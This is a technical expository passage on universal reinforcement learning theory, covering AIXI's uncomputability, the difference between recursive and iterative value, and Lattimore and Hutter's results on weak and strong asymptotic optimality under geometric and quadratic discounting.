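The discounted reward sum has this property because the rewards after step n can change it by at most Γₙ₊₁. The long-run average does not, since it can still take any value between 0 and 1 after any finite beginning. In the undiscounted waiting example, the utility lacks the property at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has utility 0, but after any number of steps the agent could still earn almost 1.

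Continuity of the utility function is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. This utility is discontinuous at the history without a press, but pressing the button immediately is optimal. If the utility is 1 only for a press within the first 100 steps, it is continuous because it depends only on those steps.

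With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is also bounded. If it were unbounded, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would allow continuations of unbounded utility, as would at least one second step after it, and so on. These steps would form an infinite history whose utility no finite beginning could determine, even approximately, contradicting continuity. Wyeth and Hutter's agents may therefore have goals other than reward, but their utilities must still be bounded.

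### Degrees of uncomputability

An optimal policy can exist even if no program can compute it. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used the *arithmetical hierarchy* to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. This hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" conditions it takes to state them.

"Does this program ever halt?" is a Σ₁ question, because it asks whether there is a step at which the program halts. Running the program can confirm a yes, but no general method confirms a no. Whether the program runs forever is a Π₁ question. "Does this program halt on every input?" is Π₂, because it asks whether for every input there is a step at which the program halts. "Does it halt on all but finitely many inputs?" is Σ₃, because it asks whether there is a bound such that for every input above it there is a step at which the program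 halts.

A question is Δₙ if it is both Σₙ and Πₙ. For Δ₁ questions, a program can always give the right answer and stop. Δ₂ questions are the limit-computable ones, for which a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, but without signalling that it has settled. For Δ₃ questions, the program also needs an *oracle* that solves the halting problem, and for Δ₄ questions it needs a stronger oracle.

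Numbers such as probabilities and values also differ in how computable they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes numbers that a program can approximate to any precision chosen in advance from limit-computable numbers, for which a program's approximations get arbitrarily close but how close they are at any point is unknown. *Lower semicomputable* numbers, which a program can approximate from below with estimates that never decrease, fall between the two.

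The universal mixture is lower semicomputable. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, this makes it a member of its own class of environments, so a theorem about all environments in the class also covers AIXI. But after a history h, the agent needs conditional probabilities, each of which is the mixture's probability of h and a continuation divided by its probability of h. The estimates of both probabilities rise as the approximation improves, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, and the conditional probability is only limit computable.

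The table gives Leike and Hutter's results. Each Δ class is an upper bound on the difficulty, and "hard" indicates a lower bound. For example, a Σ₁-hard policy could be used to answer every Σ₁ question, including whether any given program halts.

| Agent | Future that counts | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, no missing probability | Finite or infinite | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
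| Knows the environment, some missing probability | Finite, or infinite with recursive value | Δ₃, Π₂-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| Knows the environment, some missing probability | Infinite with iterative value | Δ₄, Σ₃-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |
| AIXI | Finite, or infinite with recursive value | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI | Infinite with iterative value | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |

The lower bounds for known environments hold for specially constructed environments, and those for AIXI hold for particular universal machines. In the finite case, the lifetime m is part of the input, because for any single m some program prints a finite table of the optimal actions, even if nobody knows which program it is. The interesting task is to produce the right table for any given m.

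### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, another program could use it to generate an environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture.

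AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it would receive no reward in this environment. It would learn to predict this, and the expected value of its policy would fall towards 0. The environment assigns probability 1 to every percept that AIXI receives, so the environment's weight would never fall below w. Deviating would therefore be worth at least w if rewards are non-negative, because no other environment could then reduce its value. Once the expected value of AIXI's own policy fell below w, AIXI would have to deviate from it, which is a contradiction.

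In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter prove that policies that learn to act optimally in every computable environment are uncomputable too.

### Ties between actions

To choose an action, the agent has to compare values that it can only approximate. If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.7, good enough approximations will show which is better. But if both have a value of 0.6, the estimates may keep overtaking each other, so that the agent never settles on an action. Either action would be optimal, but no finite calculation can confirm the tie. Computing an exactly optimal policy can therefore be one level harder than computing the values.

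The proof that optimal policies can be Π₂-hard uses such a tie. In a simplified version, action β gives reward 1 at every later step. After action α, the environment draws an integer i ≥ 0 with probability 2^(−i−1) and runs a given program on input i. If the program halts, α also gives reward 1 at every later step. Otherwise, the environment stops and gives no reward. The two actions tie if the program halts on every input, and β is better if it doesn't. An agent that always prefers α in a tie therefore chooses α exactly when the program halts on every input, and whether it does is a Π₂ question.

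This result depends on the tie-breaking rule. An agent that broke ties in favor of β could always choose β in this environment and would act optimally without knowing anything about the program.

An ε-optimal policy avoids the problem because it can treat nearly equal actions as equal. Leike and Hutter round the value of each action to a grid with steps of ε/2 and break ties with a fixed rule. This lowers the difficulty by one level in most rows of the table.

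The construction needs a correction, because small losses at each step can add up. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 can choose between rewards of 0.59 and 0 at every step. Choosing 0 once lowers its value by about 0.03. With ε = 0.1, both actions have the same rounded value, so the agent might choose 0 at every step and lose the full 0.59. Starting with a margin of ε/2 and halving it at each step keeps the total loss below ε. A program can calculate these margins, so the theorem still holds. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so that the policy's value converges to the optimal value.

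AIXI can remain incomputable even when near-ties are ignored. For one choice of universal machine, Leike and Hutter construct a mixture in which, after a certain history, the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8. The better action depends on whether a given program halts. Any policy whose value is within 1/9 of optimal must choose that action, so it would solve the halting problem.

### Iterative and recursive value

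The other obstacle comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite future. This *iterative* definition multiplies the sum of discounted rewards along each percept sequence of length m by the probability of the whole sequence, adds the results over all such sequences, and then lets m go to infinity. If the probabilities of the sequences of each length sum to 1, this gives the ordinary expected value.

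If the environment can end, the iterative value omits any sequence that ends before step m, along with all its rewards. In Leike and Hutter's example, action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of α is 0, so the agent chooses β, although α gives more reward.

Even a small risk of stopping can make the iterative value useless for comparing policies. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each reward. The probability of reaching step m goes to zero as m grows, so the iterative value is 0 for every policy and every summable discount.

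The *recursive* definition counts each reward with the probability of receiving it, whatever happens afterwards. It gives the value at step t as

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ(eₜ) ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) · [γₜ · rₜ + Γₜ₊₁ · V(h aₜ eₜ)]

where ν is the environment, aₜ is the policy's action and h aₜ eₜ is the history after the next percept. In the example with the 1 per cent risk, the recursive value is 0.05/(1 − 0.95 · 0.99), or about 0.84, for γ = 0.95.

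The recursive value is also easier to approximate. If rewards are non-negative, looking further ahead and improving the approximation of the environment's probabilities can only increase the estimate of expected discounted reward. A program can do both at once to produce a single increasing sequence of estimates. The value is limit computable because the program can then divide these estimates by the probability of the history and the tail weight, both of which it can also approximate from below.

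With the iterative definition, looking further ahead can add rewards but also remove sequences that stop, so the estimate can rise and fall. Its limit depends on which sequences continue forever. Whether a program keeps producing output forever is a Π₂ question, which explains the higher classes in the table.

Limiting the mixture to programs that never stop would not solve this problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in pure prediction, a mixture of only the programs that produce infinite output is not limit computable for some universal machines.

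When the value function is defined recursively, an ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable for every universal machine. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), Leike and Hutter restated all their results for this definition, which they call "arguably the correct one".

Both papers also say that AIXI itself is not limit computable. The Π₂-hardness result proves this for the iterative version with an infinite horizon, on a particular universal machine. For the recursive version, the table's lower bound is only Σ₁-hardness, which a limit-computable policy can satisfy, so these bounds leave open whether an exactly optimal recursive AIXI could be limit computable.

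### Which assumptions the proofs use

Leike and Hutter require non-negative rewards for their results about values. Their argument needs estimates that rise as the horizon grows, and with negative rewards, looking further ahead could lower the estimate. The recursive value would still be limit computable if rewards were bounded and the discount summable. Rewards beyond a given step could then change it by at most a constant multiple of the remaining tail weight, so a program could compute estimates for ever longer horizons and the error from ignoring later rewards would shrink to zero. This reasoning does not apply to the iterative value, because the environment might stop after any number of steps and cancel rewards that the agent has already received.

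The discount itself only has to be lower semicomputable for the results about AIXI. This includes even Hutter's uncomputable weights of 2^(−K(k)).

The most favourable entry in the table, the computable ε-optimal policy for an agent that knows its environment, requires the stronger assumption that the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to 1. This makes the environment's probabilities computable. For example, if a program has found lower bounds of 0.30 and 0.69 for the only two possible percepts, the first probability must lie between 0.30 and 0.31. In a semimeasure, the lower bounds need not approach a sum of 1. If they stalled at 0.30 and 0.40, there would be no way to tell from them whether the remaining 0.30 was permanently missing or still to be assigned.

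The program then ignores all rewards beyond the effective horizon that covers all but ε/2 of the remaining discount weight, which leaves a finite tree to search. To find this horizon, it must compute the tail weight, which is the sum of all discount weights from a given step onward. A program that can compute each weight may not be able to compute this infinite sum, so *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explicitly assumes that both the discount and its tail weight are computable. Geometric and quadratic discounts meet both conditions, so the search can finish under either, though how long it takes depends on the horizon.

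### What limit computability offers

A limit-computable policy has an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet this standard, because an ideal that no ordinary program could approach would be useless as a guide to practice. The ε-optimal recursive AIXI meets it.

The guarantee is weak for an agent that has to act. It must choose at each step without knowing whether its provisional answer is right, and each new percept starts a new calculation with the same uncertainty. For the universal machines with the Σ₁-hardness result, no computable formula can give a sufficient waiting time for every history. If one did, a program could wait that long and then output the answer, so the policy would be computable. In contrast, Leike and Hutter note that planning in a known finite Markov decision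 process is *P-complete*, so the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

For some of their agents, Wyeth and Hutter assume that the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and that any missing probability counts as the worst possible continuation. The optimal value at the start is then lower semicomputable, which is a stronger property than limit computability. This covers discounted rewards if they are non-negative and a reward of 0 is possible. If rewards can be negative and the agent keeps what it has earned when the environment stops, the value is not lower semicomputable in general.

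Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that lower semicomputable values, which a program can approximate from below, do not improve the result for AIXI's policy. Constructing a limit-computable ε-optimal policy only requires limit-computable values. Learning from percepts involves division, which can destroy lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter avoid the division by having the agent maximise the observed history's contribution to the original expected utility, which ranks its options the same way. Their result may be more useful for AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Lower semicomputable values can help to prove that AIXItl approaches the ideal agent as these limits increase, depending on the strength of its proof system.

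## Lattimore and Hutter on discounting and asymptotic optimality

With bounded rewards and a summable discount, every environment has an optimal policy, but an agent can follow it from the start only if it knows the environment. An agent that has to learn makes mistakes while it explores, so we can ask at most that it eventually does as well as an informed agent would in its place. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter asked whether a single policy can achieve this in every deterministic computable environment. Their answer depends on the discount, which determines how far ahead the agent looks.

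Lattimore and Hutter considered only deterministic environments because these already raise the interesting difficulties. Their negative results carry over to any larger class, including the one AIXI uses, because a policy that fails in one environment fails in every class containing that environment.

### Strong and weak optimality

Let hₜ be the history that a policy π produces in an environment μ before step t. From this history, the policy has a value V^π(hₜ), and the best possible policy has a value V*(hₜ). The gap at step t is

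dₜ = V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ)

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, dₜ converges to 0 as t goes to infinity. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the average gap (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n converges to 0 as n goes to infinity. The strong property implies the weak one, because if a sequence converges to 0, so does the average of its first n terms.

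A weakly optimal policy may make infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Suppose *up* always gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives nothing, and a policy takes *down* only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.95, the present reward carries 5 per cent of the weight, so the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value is at least 0.025 at each of these steps and does not converge to 0. But each missed reward adds at most 1/2 to the sum of the gaps over all steps, because its weights at that step and all earlier ones (0.05, 0.05 · 0.95, 0.05 · 0.95² and so on) add up to at most 1. The policy makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so the average gap over those steps is at most about 0.00001.

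Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak definition is somewhat arbitrary, since one could instead require the number of serious mistakes to grow more slowly than log n. They chose the weakest requirement of this kind that still made sense to them, which makes the negative results about it more striking.

Both definitions measure the gap on the agent's own history. It would be too much to ask that the agent match what an informed agent could have earned from the beginning. Suppose that in one environment, starting with *up* leads to a reward of 1 forever and starting with *down* leads to 0 forever, while in another environment the effects are reversed. Both environments are computable, and the agent has no evidence about which one it is in, so every deterministic policy gets nothing in one of them. On the agent's own history, the question is only whether it makes the best of its present situation.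 (The older notion of a *self-optimising* policy requires convergence on every history, which is much harder to achieve.)

With this choice, an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal. After the wrong first action, the agent's value and the value of the best policy are both 0, so the gap between them is 0. Lattimore and Hutter consider this defect unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. They note that it also affects the "probably approximately correct" guarantees proved for Markov decision processes.

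### Why no policy is strongly optimal

The first negative result is that no policy is strongly optimal in the class when the discount is computable. For any policy, the proof constructs two environments that are indistinguishable under that policy.

In the first environment, *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 0 at every step. Always choosing *up* is optimal and has a value of 1/2. The value of any strongly optimal policy π in this environment must therefore converge to 1/2.

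Such a policy cannot keep testing *down* for long periods. For each step t, take the shortest run of steps from t on that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.95, this run is six steps long. If π takes *down* throughout the run, it can earn 1/2 only on the remaining steps, so its value at step t is below 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8 and the gap is more than 1/8. Since the gap converges to 0, there is a step T after which π never takes *down* for a whole run.

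The second environment is the same as the first until step T. From then on, *up* still gives a reward of 1/2, while *down* gives 0 until the last step of a complete run of *down*, and 1 from that step onward. Because π never completes a run, it receives the same percepts as in the first environment, acts in the same way and never has a value above 1/2.

An agent that took *down* at every step from some t after T would do better. The steps before the last step of the run carry at most a quarter of the weight, and the agent would earn 1 at every step from that last step on, so its value would be at least 3/4. The gap for π is therefore at least 1/4 at every step from T on, which contradicts the assumption that π is strongly optimal.

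The second environment must be computable to belong to the class. Its program can contain the number T, which exists even if nobody can calculate it, so it does not have to simulate π, which may be uncomputable. The program must also work out how long each run must be, which requires a computable discount or, more strictly, a computable horizon, which the usual discounts have. The theorem does not cover Hutter's weights of 2^(−K(k)), for example. Lattimore and Hutter think some uncomputable discounts probably allow strongly optimal policies, but they expect these discounts to be pathological.

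Lattimore and Hutter explain the result by saying that a strongly optimal agent must essentially stop exploring, and the environment can then change without the agent detecting it. The geometric agent must stop even single tests of *down*, because each one causes a gap of at least 0.025.

The paper's abstract says that "no agent" can be strongly optimal, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the proof covers only deterministic policies. A randomised policy can run infinitely many tests even as the probability of a test shrinks towards zero, so there need not be a last test at some known step T. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct a strongly optimal agent for discounts with a bounded horizon.

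### Why no computable policy is weakly optimal

The second negative result has a much shorter proof and holds for every discount. Suppose a program computes a policy π. Another program can then run π on the history so far to predict its next action, and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

This environment is computable. An agent that always deviated from π would earn 1 at every step, so the optimal value is 1. The policy π earns 0, so the gap is 1 at every step, and the average gap is also 1.

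Lattimore and Hutter take the idea from Shane Legg's work on prediction and say it contains nothing really new. It does not apply to uncomputable policies, because the environment built from such a policy would generally be uncomputable too, and so outside the class. An uncomputable policy could therefore still be weakly optimal.

### Why quadratic discounting rules out weak optimality

With the quadratic discount, whose weights are 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. The proof again uses a reward that the agent can find only through a long test, but now the agent loses too much while testing, even when we average over its whole life.

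In the first environment, *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 1/2 − ε. With ε = 1/4, *down* gives 1/4. The optimal policy always takes *up* and has a value of 1/2. If the agent runs a test by taking *down* at every step from step t until it reaches step 2t, it receives 1/4 less than it would from *up* at each of those t steps.

The effect on the average gap can be calculated one reward at a time. The tail weight at step k is 1/k, so the reward at step s has weight k/(s(s + 1)) in the normalised value at step k. For k from 1 to s, these weights add up to 1/2, because 1 + 2 + … + s = s(s + 1)/2. Each missed 1/4 therefore adds 1/8 to the sum of the gaps. The whole test adds t/8, so the average gap over the 2t steps that have passed is 1/16.

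The result does not depend on t. A test that starts at step 1,000 lasts 1,000 steps and one that starts at step one million lasts a million steps, but both leave the average gap at 1/16 or more when they end. The agent can space its tests further and further apart, so that the average recovers in between, but each new test pushes it back up to at least 1/16. A policy that runs infinitely many tests is therefore not weakly optimal. (Lattimore and Hutter use a rougher estimate of ε/16, or 1/64, which is enough for the proof.)

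A weakly optimal policy must therefore start no more tests from some step T onwards. The second environment is the same as the first, except that completing a test started at T or later unlocks a permanent reward of 1 for *down*. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at or below 1/2.

An agent that took *down* from step t onwards, with t at least T, would earn 1/4 until step 2t and 1 at every later step. Under the quadratic discount, these two periods have equal weight, so the value is

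1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/8

The policy therefore has a gap of at least 1/8 at every step from T on, and the average gap cannot converge to 0. (The paper's printed definition of this environment appears to swap the payoffs of *up* and *down* before the reward is unlocked. The payoffs given here are the ones its calculation uses.)

The agent therefore loses value whether or not it keeps testing. For a general ε, testing raises the average gap to ε/4, which shrinks with ε but stays positive. Giving up on tests loses a value of 1/4 − ε/2.

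The long test matters to this agent only because its horizon grows with its age, so at step t, a reward that takes another t steps to unlock is still worth a great deal. At step 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.95 would multiply such a reward by 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10^(−23). That agent could ignore the reward and still be almost exactly optimal.

This weakens the case for quadratic discounting. Its growing horizon removes the need to choose a time scale, but in a class this large, it also forces the agent to spend a fixed share of its life on tests.

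### A policy that works for geometric discounting

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. It starts from a fixed list of all these environments, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and combines two kinds of behaviour:

- Most of the time, the agent finds the first environment on the list that would have produced exactly the percepts in its history. It treats this environment as its model and takes the action that is optimal in it.
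- At each step t, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. The burst lasts about log t steps, during which the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. (With more than two actions, it would choose among them at random.)

If the logarithms are to base 2, a burst that starts at step 1,000 lasts about 10 steps and one that starts at step one million lasts about 20.

The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one model. The agent permanently rules out any environment that conflicts with the history, so it only moves down the list. It cannot move past the true environment μ, which never conflicts with the history. It therefore keeps some model ν forever after finitely many changes. This model may not be the true environment, because the two may differ in what would follow actions the agent has not taken.

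Lattimore and Hutter next use what they call the *approximation lemma* to show that a permanent error in the model cannot reduce value much on average. Suppose the next h steps carry more than a share 1 − ε of the remaining discount weight. If two policies lead to the same actions and percepts over those steps, their values differ by less than ε, because bounded rewards limit the influence of the later steps. For the same reason, a policy has nearly equal values in two environments that respond to it the same way for h steps.

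If μ and ν would respond identically for the next h steps to both the plan that is best in μ and the plan that is best in ν, then each plan has nearly the same value in both environments. The plan that is best in ν is worth at least as much in ν as the other plan, so its value in μ is less than 2ε below the optimum. If its value in μ is 2ε or more below the optimum, following one of the two plans for h steps would produce a percept that conflicts with ν and eliminates it.

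Lattimore and Hutter's lemma considers only the plan that is best in the true environment, which is not quite enough to prove the theorem. Suppose *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 0, but the model predicts that *down* gives 1. An agent that follows the truly best plan, always *up*, never discovers the error. Following the model's plan, *down*, exposes it immediately, so the theorem still holds if one considers both plans.

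Suppose the agent's final model were bad enough to keep the average gap from converging to 0. Then, infinitely often, steps with a large gap would make up at least some fixed share of all the steps so far. The probabilities 1/t of starting a burst at these steps would sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent would start infinitely many bursts at such steps. If the starting probability were 1/t² instead, the sum would be finite and the bursts would eventually stop.

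During each of these bursts, the coin tosses reproduce a particular plan for h steps with probability 2^(−h). With a geometric discount, h is constant, so the bursts eventually become longer than h and this probability does not shrink. Even if it is tiny, at least one of the infinitely many attempts succeeds with probability 1. The agent would then have to drop its model, which contradicts the assumption that the model was final.

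### Why the agent can afford to explore

The exploration must also lower the agent's value so little that the average gap still converges to 0. Each burst lowers the value while it lasts and noticeably lowers it during the h steps before, because the value at those steps already includes the rewards the agent will miss. At every other step, the agent will follow its model for at least the next h steps, so by the approximation lemma its value is within ε of the value of the model's best plan.

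Lattimore and Hutter show that, on average, fewer than i(i + 1)h of the first 2^i steps fall within reach of a burst. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the horizon h is 90. The bound is 37,800 of the first 2^20 steps (about a million), or 3.6 per cent, and 83,700 of the first 2^30 steps (about a billion), or 0.008 per cent. The share goes to zero because the horizon stays at 90 while the agent's age grows.

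An agent with quadratic discounting would need bursts of about t steps instead of log t. If it started them with the same probability 1/t, it would be exploring at about half of all steps, because the chance that no burst has started between steps n/2 and n is about 1/2. Starting bursts less often would not be enough, since each completed test lowers the average by a fixed amount.

The exploratory actions must come in bursts. If the agent instead decided separately at each step t whether to explore, with probability 1/t, the chance of exploring at two consecutive steps would be about 1/t². These chances have a finite sum, so the agent would eventually stop exploring twice in a row and could miss a reward that requires two unusual actions in succession.

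The theorem holds with probability 1 because the policy depends on random numbers. Lattimore and Hutter say one can also build a deterministic version by replacing the random numbers with fixed sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. They describe the proof as delicate and warn that it may not extend to environments that involve chance.

The agent's continued exploration can also harm it in a way that the theorem does not measure. If a single wrong action can lead into a trap at any time, the coin tosses will eventually lead the agent into it, and from then on the agent counts as optimal.

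Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI, by contrast, eventually stops exploring in some environments, so it is not even weakly optimal. If the list of environments starts with the simplest, Lattimore and Hutter expect the two agents to behave similarly apart from the exploration, and they believe AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in the same way.

### Horizons between constant and linear

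The two theorems cover a horizon that never grows and one that grows in proportion to the agent's age. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter had not proved what they expected for other discounts, and they listed a complete classification among the open questions.

They believed that the negative result for quadratic discounting should extend to any computable discount whose horizon exceeds some fixed multiple of t infinitely often, though they expected the proof to be "messy". Lattimore later proved a result of this kind in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that result is that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the horizon becomes negligible compared with t.

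Lattimore and Hutter expected the exploring policy to work for horizons that grow no faster than a multiple of log t. The exploration bursts would have to grow with the horizon, and the probability of starting one would have to be adjusted so that bursts were frequent enough to expose errors but rare enough not to hurt performance too much. They thought this would not be very difficult.

But coin tosses would not be enough for some of these discounts. Suppose a hidden reward at step t requires a particular series of 2 log₂ t actions. Coin tosses produce that series with probability 2^(−2 log₂ t), or 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent might never find the reward even if it tossed coins at every step. Under a constant horizon, the required series has a fixed length, so this problem does not arise. For longer horizons, the agent would need a better way of choosing what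 to try, such as testing the plans that are best in other environments consistent with its history.

### Replies to the incomputability result

No computable policy is weakly optimal in the full class, so nobody can build an agent with this property. The exploring policy is uncomputable because it requires random numbers, which no program can generate by itself. It also requires a list of exactly the computable environments, which no program can produce because it cannot exclude all the programs that stall.

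One of Lattimore and Hutter's replies is that a program with access to genuine random noise might be weakly optimal, since their proof does not rule this out. They consider it unlikely and leave the question open.

A small change to the proof seems to rule it out as well, if a program can calculate the policy's action probabilities. With two actions, the environment can calculate these probabilities to within 0.05, then give a reward of 1 for the action that appears less likely and 0 for the other. An informed agent can earn 1 at every step. The policy takes the rewarded action with a probability of at most 0.55, so its value is at most 0.55 and the gap is at least 0.45 at every step. Choosing actions at random doesn't prevent this, because the environment needs only the action probabilities, not the next action.

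A better reply is that these environments are contrived. An environment that punishes whatever a given policy does must be roughly as complex as the policy, and the world does not generally seem to punish agents in this way. Lattimore and Hutter make an exception for environments that contain another learning agent, where each agent might need to keep becoming more complex than the other, without limit.

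A large class that leaves out such environments may still have a computable solution. If a program can list all the environments in the class and each of them is computable, the exploring policy can be computed with only a source of random numbers. Lattimore and Hutter's example is the class of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

One can also relax the demand for computability. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable. As with AIXI, limit computability is a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act at every step.

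In their remaining replies, Lattimore and Hutter question whether asymptotic optimality is the right standard. Even the weak version may be too strong, and if so, we should look for a weaker property that is still useful. They add that in practice people usually care about what an agent does fairly soon, which no result about the limit can guarantee.

Their own policy illustrates this. Between step one million and step two million, it starts about 0.7 bursts on average, each lasting about 20 steps. If a hidden reward requires ten *downs* in a row, a given burst has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing them. The agent will eventually find the reward with probability 1, but it will probably not have found it after two million steps.

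## Which learning agents reach optimality, and under which discounts

In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter showed that a horizon growing in proportion to the agent's age can rule out even weak optimality in the class of all computable environments. In 2002, Hutter found that in some smaller classes a growing horizon is what a learning agent needs to reach optimality. That result concerns *Bayesian agents*, which plan as AIXI does but may use a mixture over any countable class of environments.

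### The self-optimising property

Suppose a policy π′ controls the agent until step t, when another policy π takes over. π is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if, for every environment in the class and every π′, the gap between the optimal value and the value of π at the takeover goes to 0 as t grows. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this only when π itself produced the earlier history. A self-optimising policy must also perform well after uninformative histories. If π′ never tried a certain action, π has to find out what the action does, and when t is large, it must do so with almost no loss of value.

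Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, so is the Bayesian agent for that class. Let w(ν | h) be the weight of environment ν after history h, let V^B be the value of the Bayesian agent and let μ be the true environment. Then

w(μ | h) · [V*_μ(h) − V^B_μ(h)] ≤ Σ(ν) w(ν | h) · [V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h)]

The left side is one term of the Bayesian agent's weighted gap, and the other terms cannot be negative. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted value, so no policy has a smaller weighted gap. If π is self-optimising, the right side goes to 0. The weight of the true environment stays away from 0 with probability 1, so the Bayesian agent's gap in that environment also goes to 0.

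A crude policy is therefore enough for the proof. Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes, in which some policy keeps returning to every state. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, the crude policy can ignore the whole history, explore from scratch and then exploit what it has found. For any given process and desired accuracy, a fixed number of exploratory steps is enough.

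Suppose that number is 1,000. With a quadratic discount, the next 1,000 steps carry half of the remaining weight at step 1,000 but 0.1 per cent at step one million, so the loss from starting again shrinks towards zero. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.95, the next 1,000 steps carry almost all of the remaining weight at every step, so the loss does not shrink and the proof fails.

### How a geometric discounter can settle for the worse arm

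A *bandit* is an environment in which the agent chooses among actions, called arms, whose rewards do not depend on earlier choices. Mistakes do little harm, because a bad choice lowers only one reward.

Suppose arm A always gives 0.6. Arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the better case. One trial of B reveals which case holds. If the agent makes the trial at step s, it has a 0.05 chance of gaining 0.4 at that step and every later one, and a 0.95 chance of losing 0.6 once. The expected benefit is

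0.05 · 0.4 · Γₛ − 0.95 · 0.6 · γₛ = 0.02 · Γₛ − 0.57 · γₛ

which is positive only if the quasi-horizon Γₛ/γₛ exceeds 28.5. For γ = 0.95 it is 20 at every step, so the agent never tries B. If B in fact gives 1, the gap is 0.4 forever. An agent with γ = 0.97 has a quasi-horizon of 33 and would try B at once, but for any fixed γ below 1 a small enough initial probability has the same effect.

With the quadratic discount, the quasi-horizon is s + 1. From step 28, trying B is better than never trying it. But the best plan is to wait until step 55 or 56 (the two are equally good), because the weight of a possible loss falls faster than the weight of the rewards still to come. The agent then learns which arm is better and keeps choosing it.

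The geometric agent makes no mistake by its own standard, because it maximises its expected discounted reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that Bayesian agents can fail to become asymptotically optimal even when the class is a finite set of deterministic environments, each with positive weight.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

A growing horizon does not make AIXI asymptotically optimal, because its class contains environments where mistakes are much harder to recover from. Orseau published proofs in 2010 and 2013 that Bayesian agents are not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike's version applies to every computable discount, whether the horizon is fixed or growing, and to every prior that gives each environment positive weight.

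In the environment μ of this proof, *stay* gives a reward of 1/2. Taking *explore* at step t leads into a dead end with no rewards, which lasts long enough to cover all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight, after which the agent returns to the start. At step 1,000, the dead end lasts 135 steps under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95 and 999,000 steps under quadratic discounting. The discount must be computable so that the environment can compute this length.

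Suppose the agent explored infinitely often. At each step t where it explored, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so its expected value at these steps would also go to 0. But μ is deterministic and never conflicts with the history, so its weight never falls below its initial weight w. Always choosing *stay* would therefore have an expected value of at least w/2, and the agent would prefer it. This contradiction shows that the agent explores only finitely often.

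A second environment is identical until after the agent's last exploration, but from then on *explore* gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent keeps choosing *stay* and has a gap of 1/2 forever, so it is not even weakly optimal. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides at some point that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration would not be worthwhile.

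### Optimistic agents

One remedy is to make the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know. Sunehag and Hutter's agent considers all environments consistent with its history, picks the one in which some policy could earn the most, and follows that policy until a percept contradicts that environment. In the bandit example, it tries arm B at the first step, however improbable the better case is. If it receives 0, it discards that case and has lost one reward.

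For a finite class of deterministic environments and a geometric discount, this agent is exactly optimal from some step on. Only finitely many contradictions can occur, so the agent eventually keeps one hypothesis forever. From then on it earns the value that hypothesis predicts, which is the highest available in any of the remaining environments. The true environment is one of these, so no policy can do better in it. The proof relies on time consistency, which ensures that the most promising plan remains so until a percept contradicts it.

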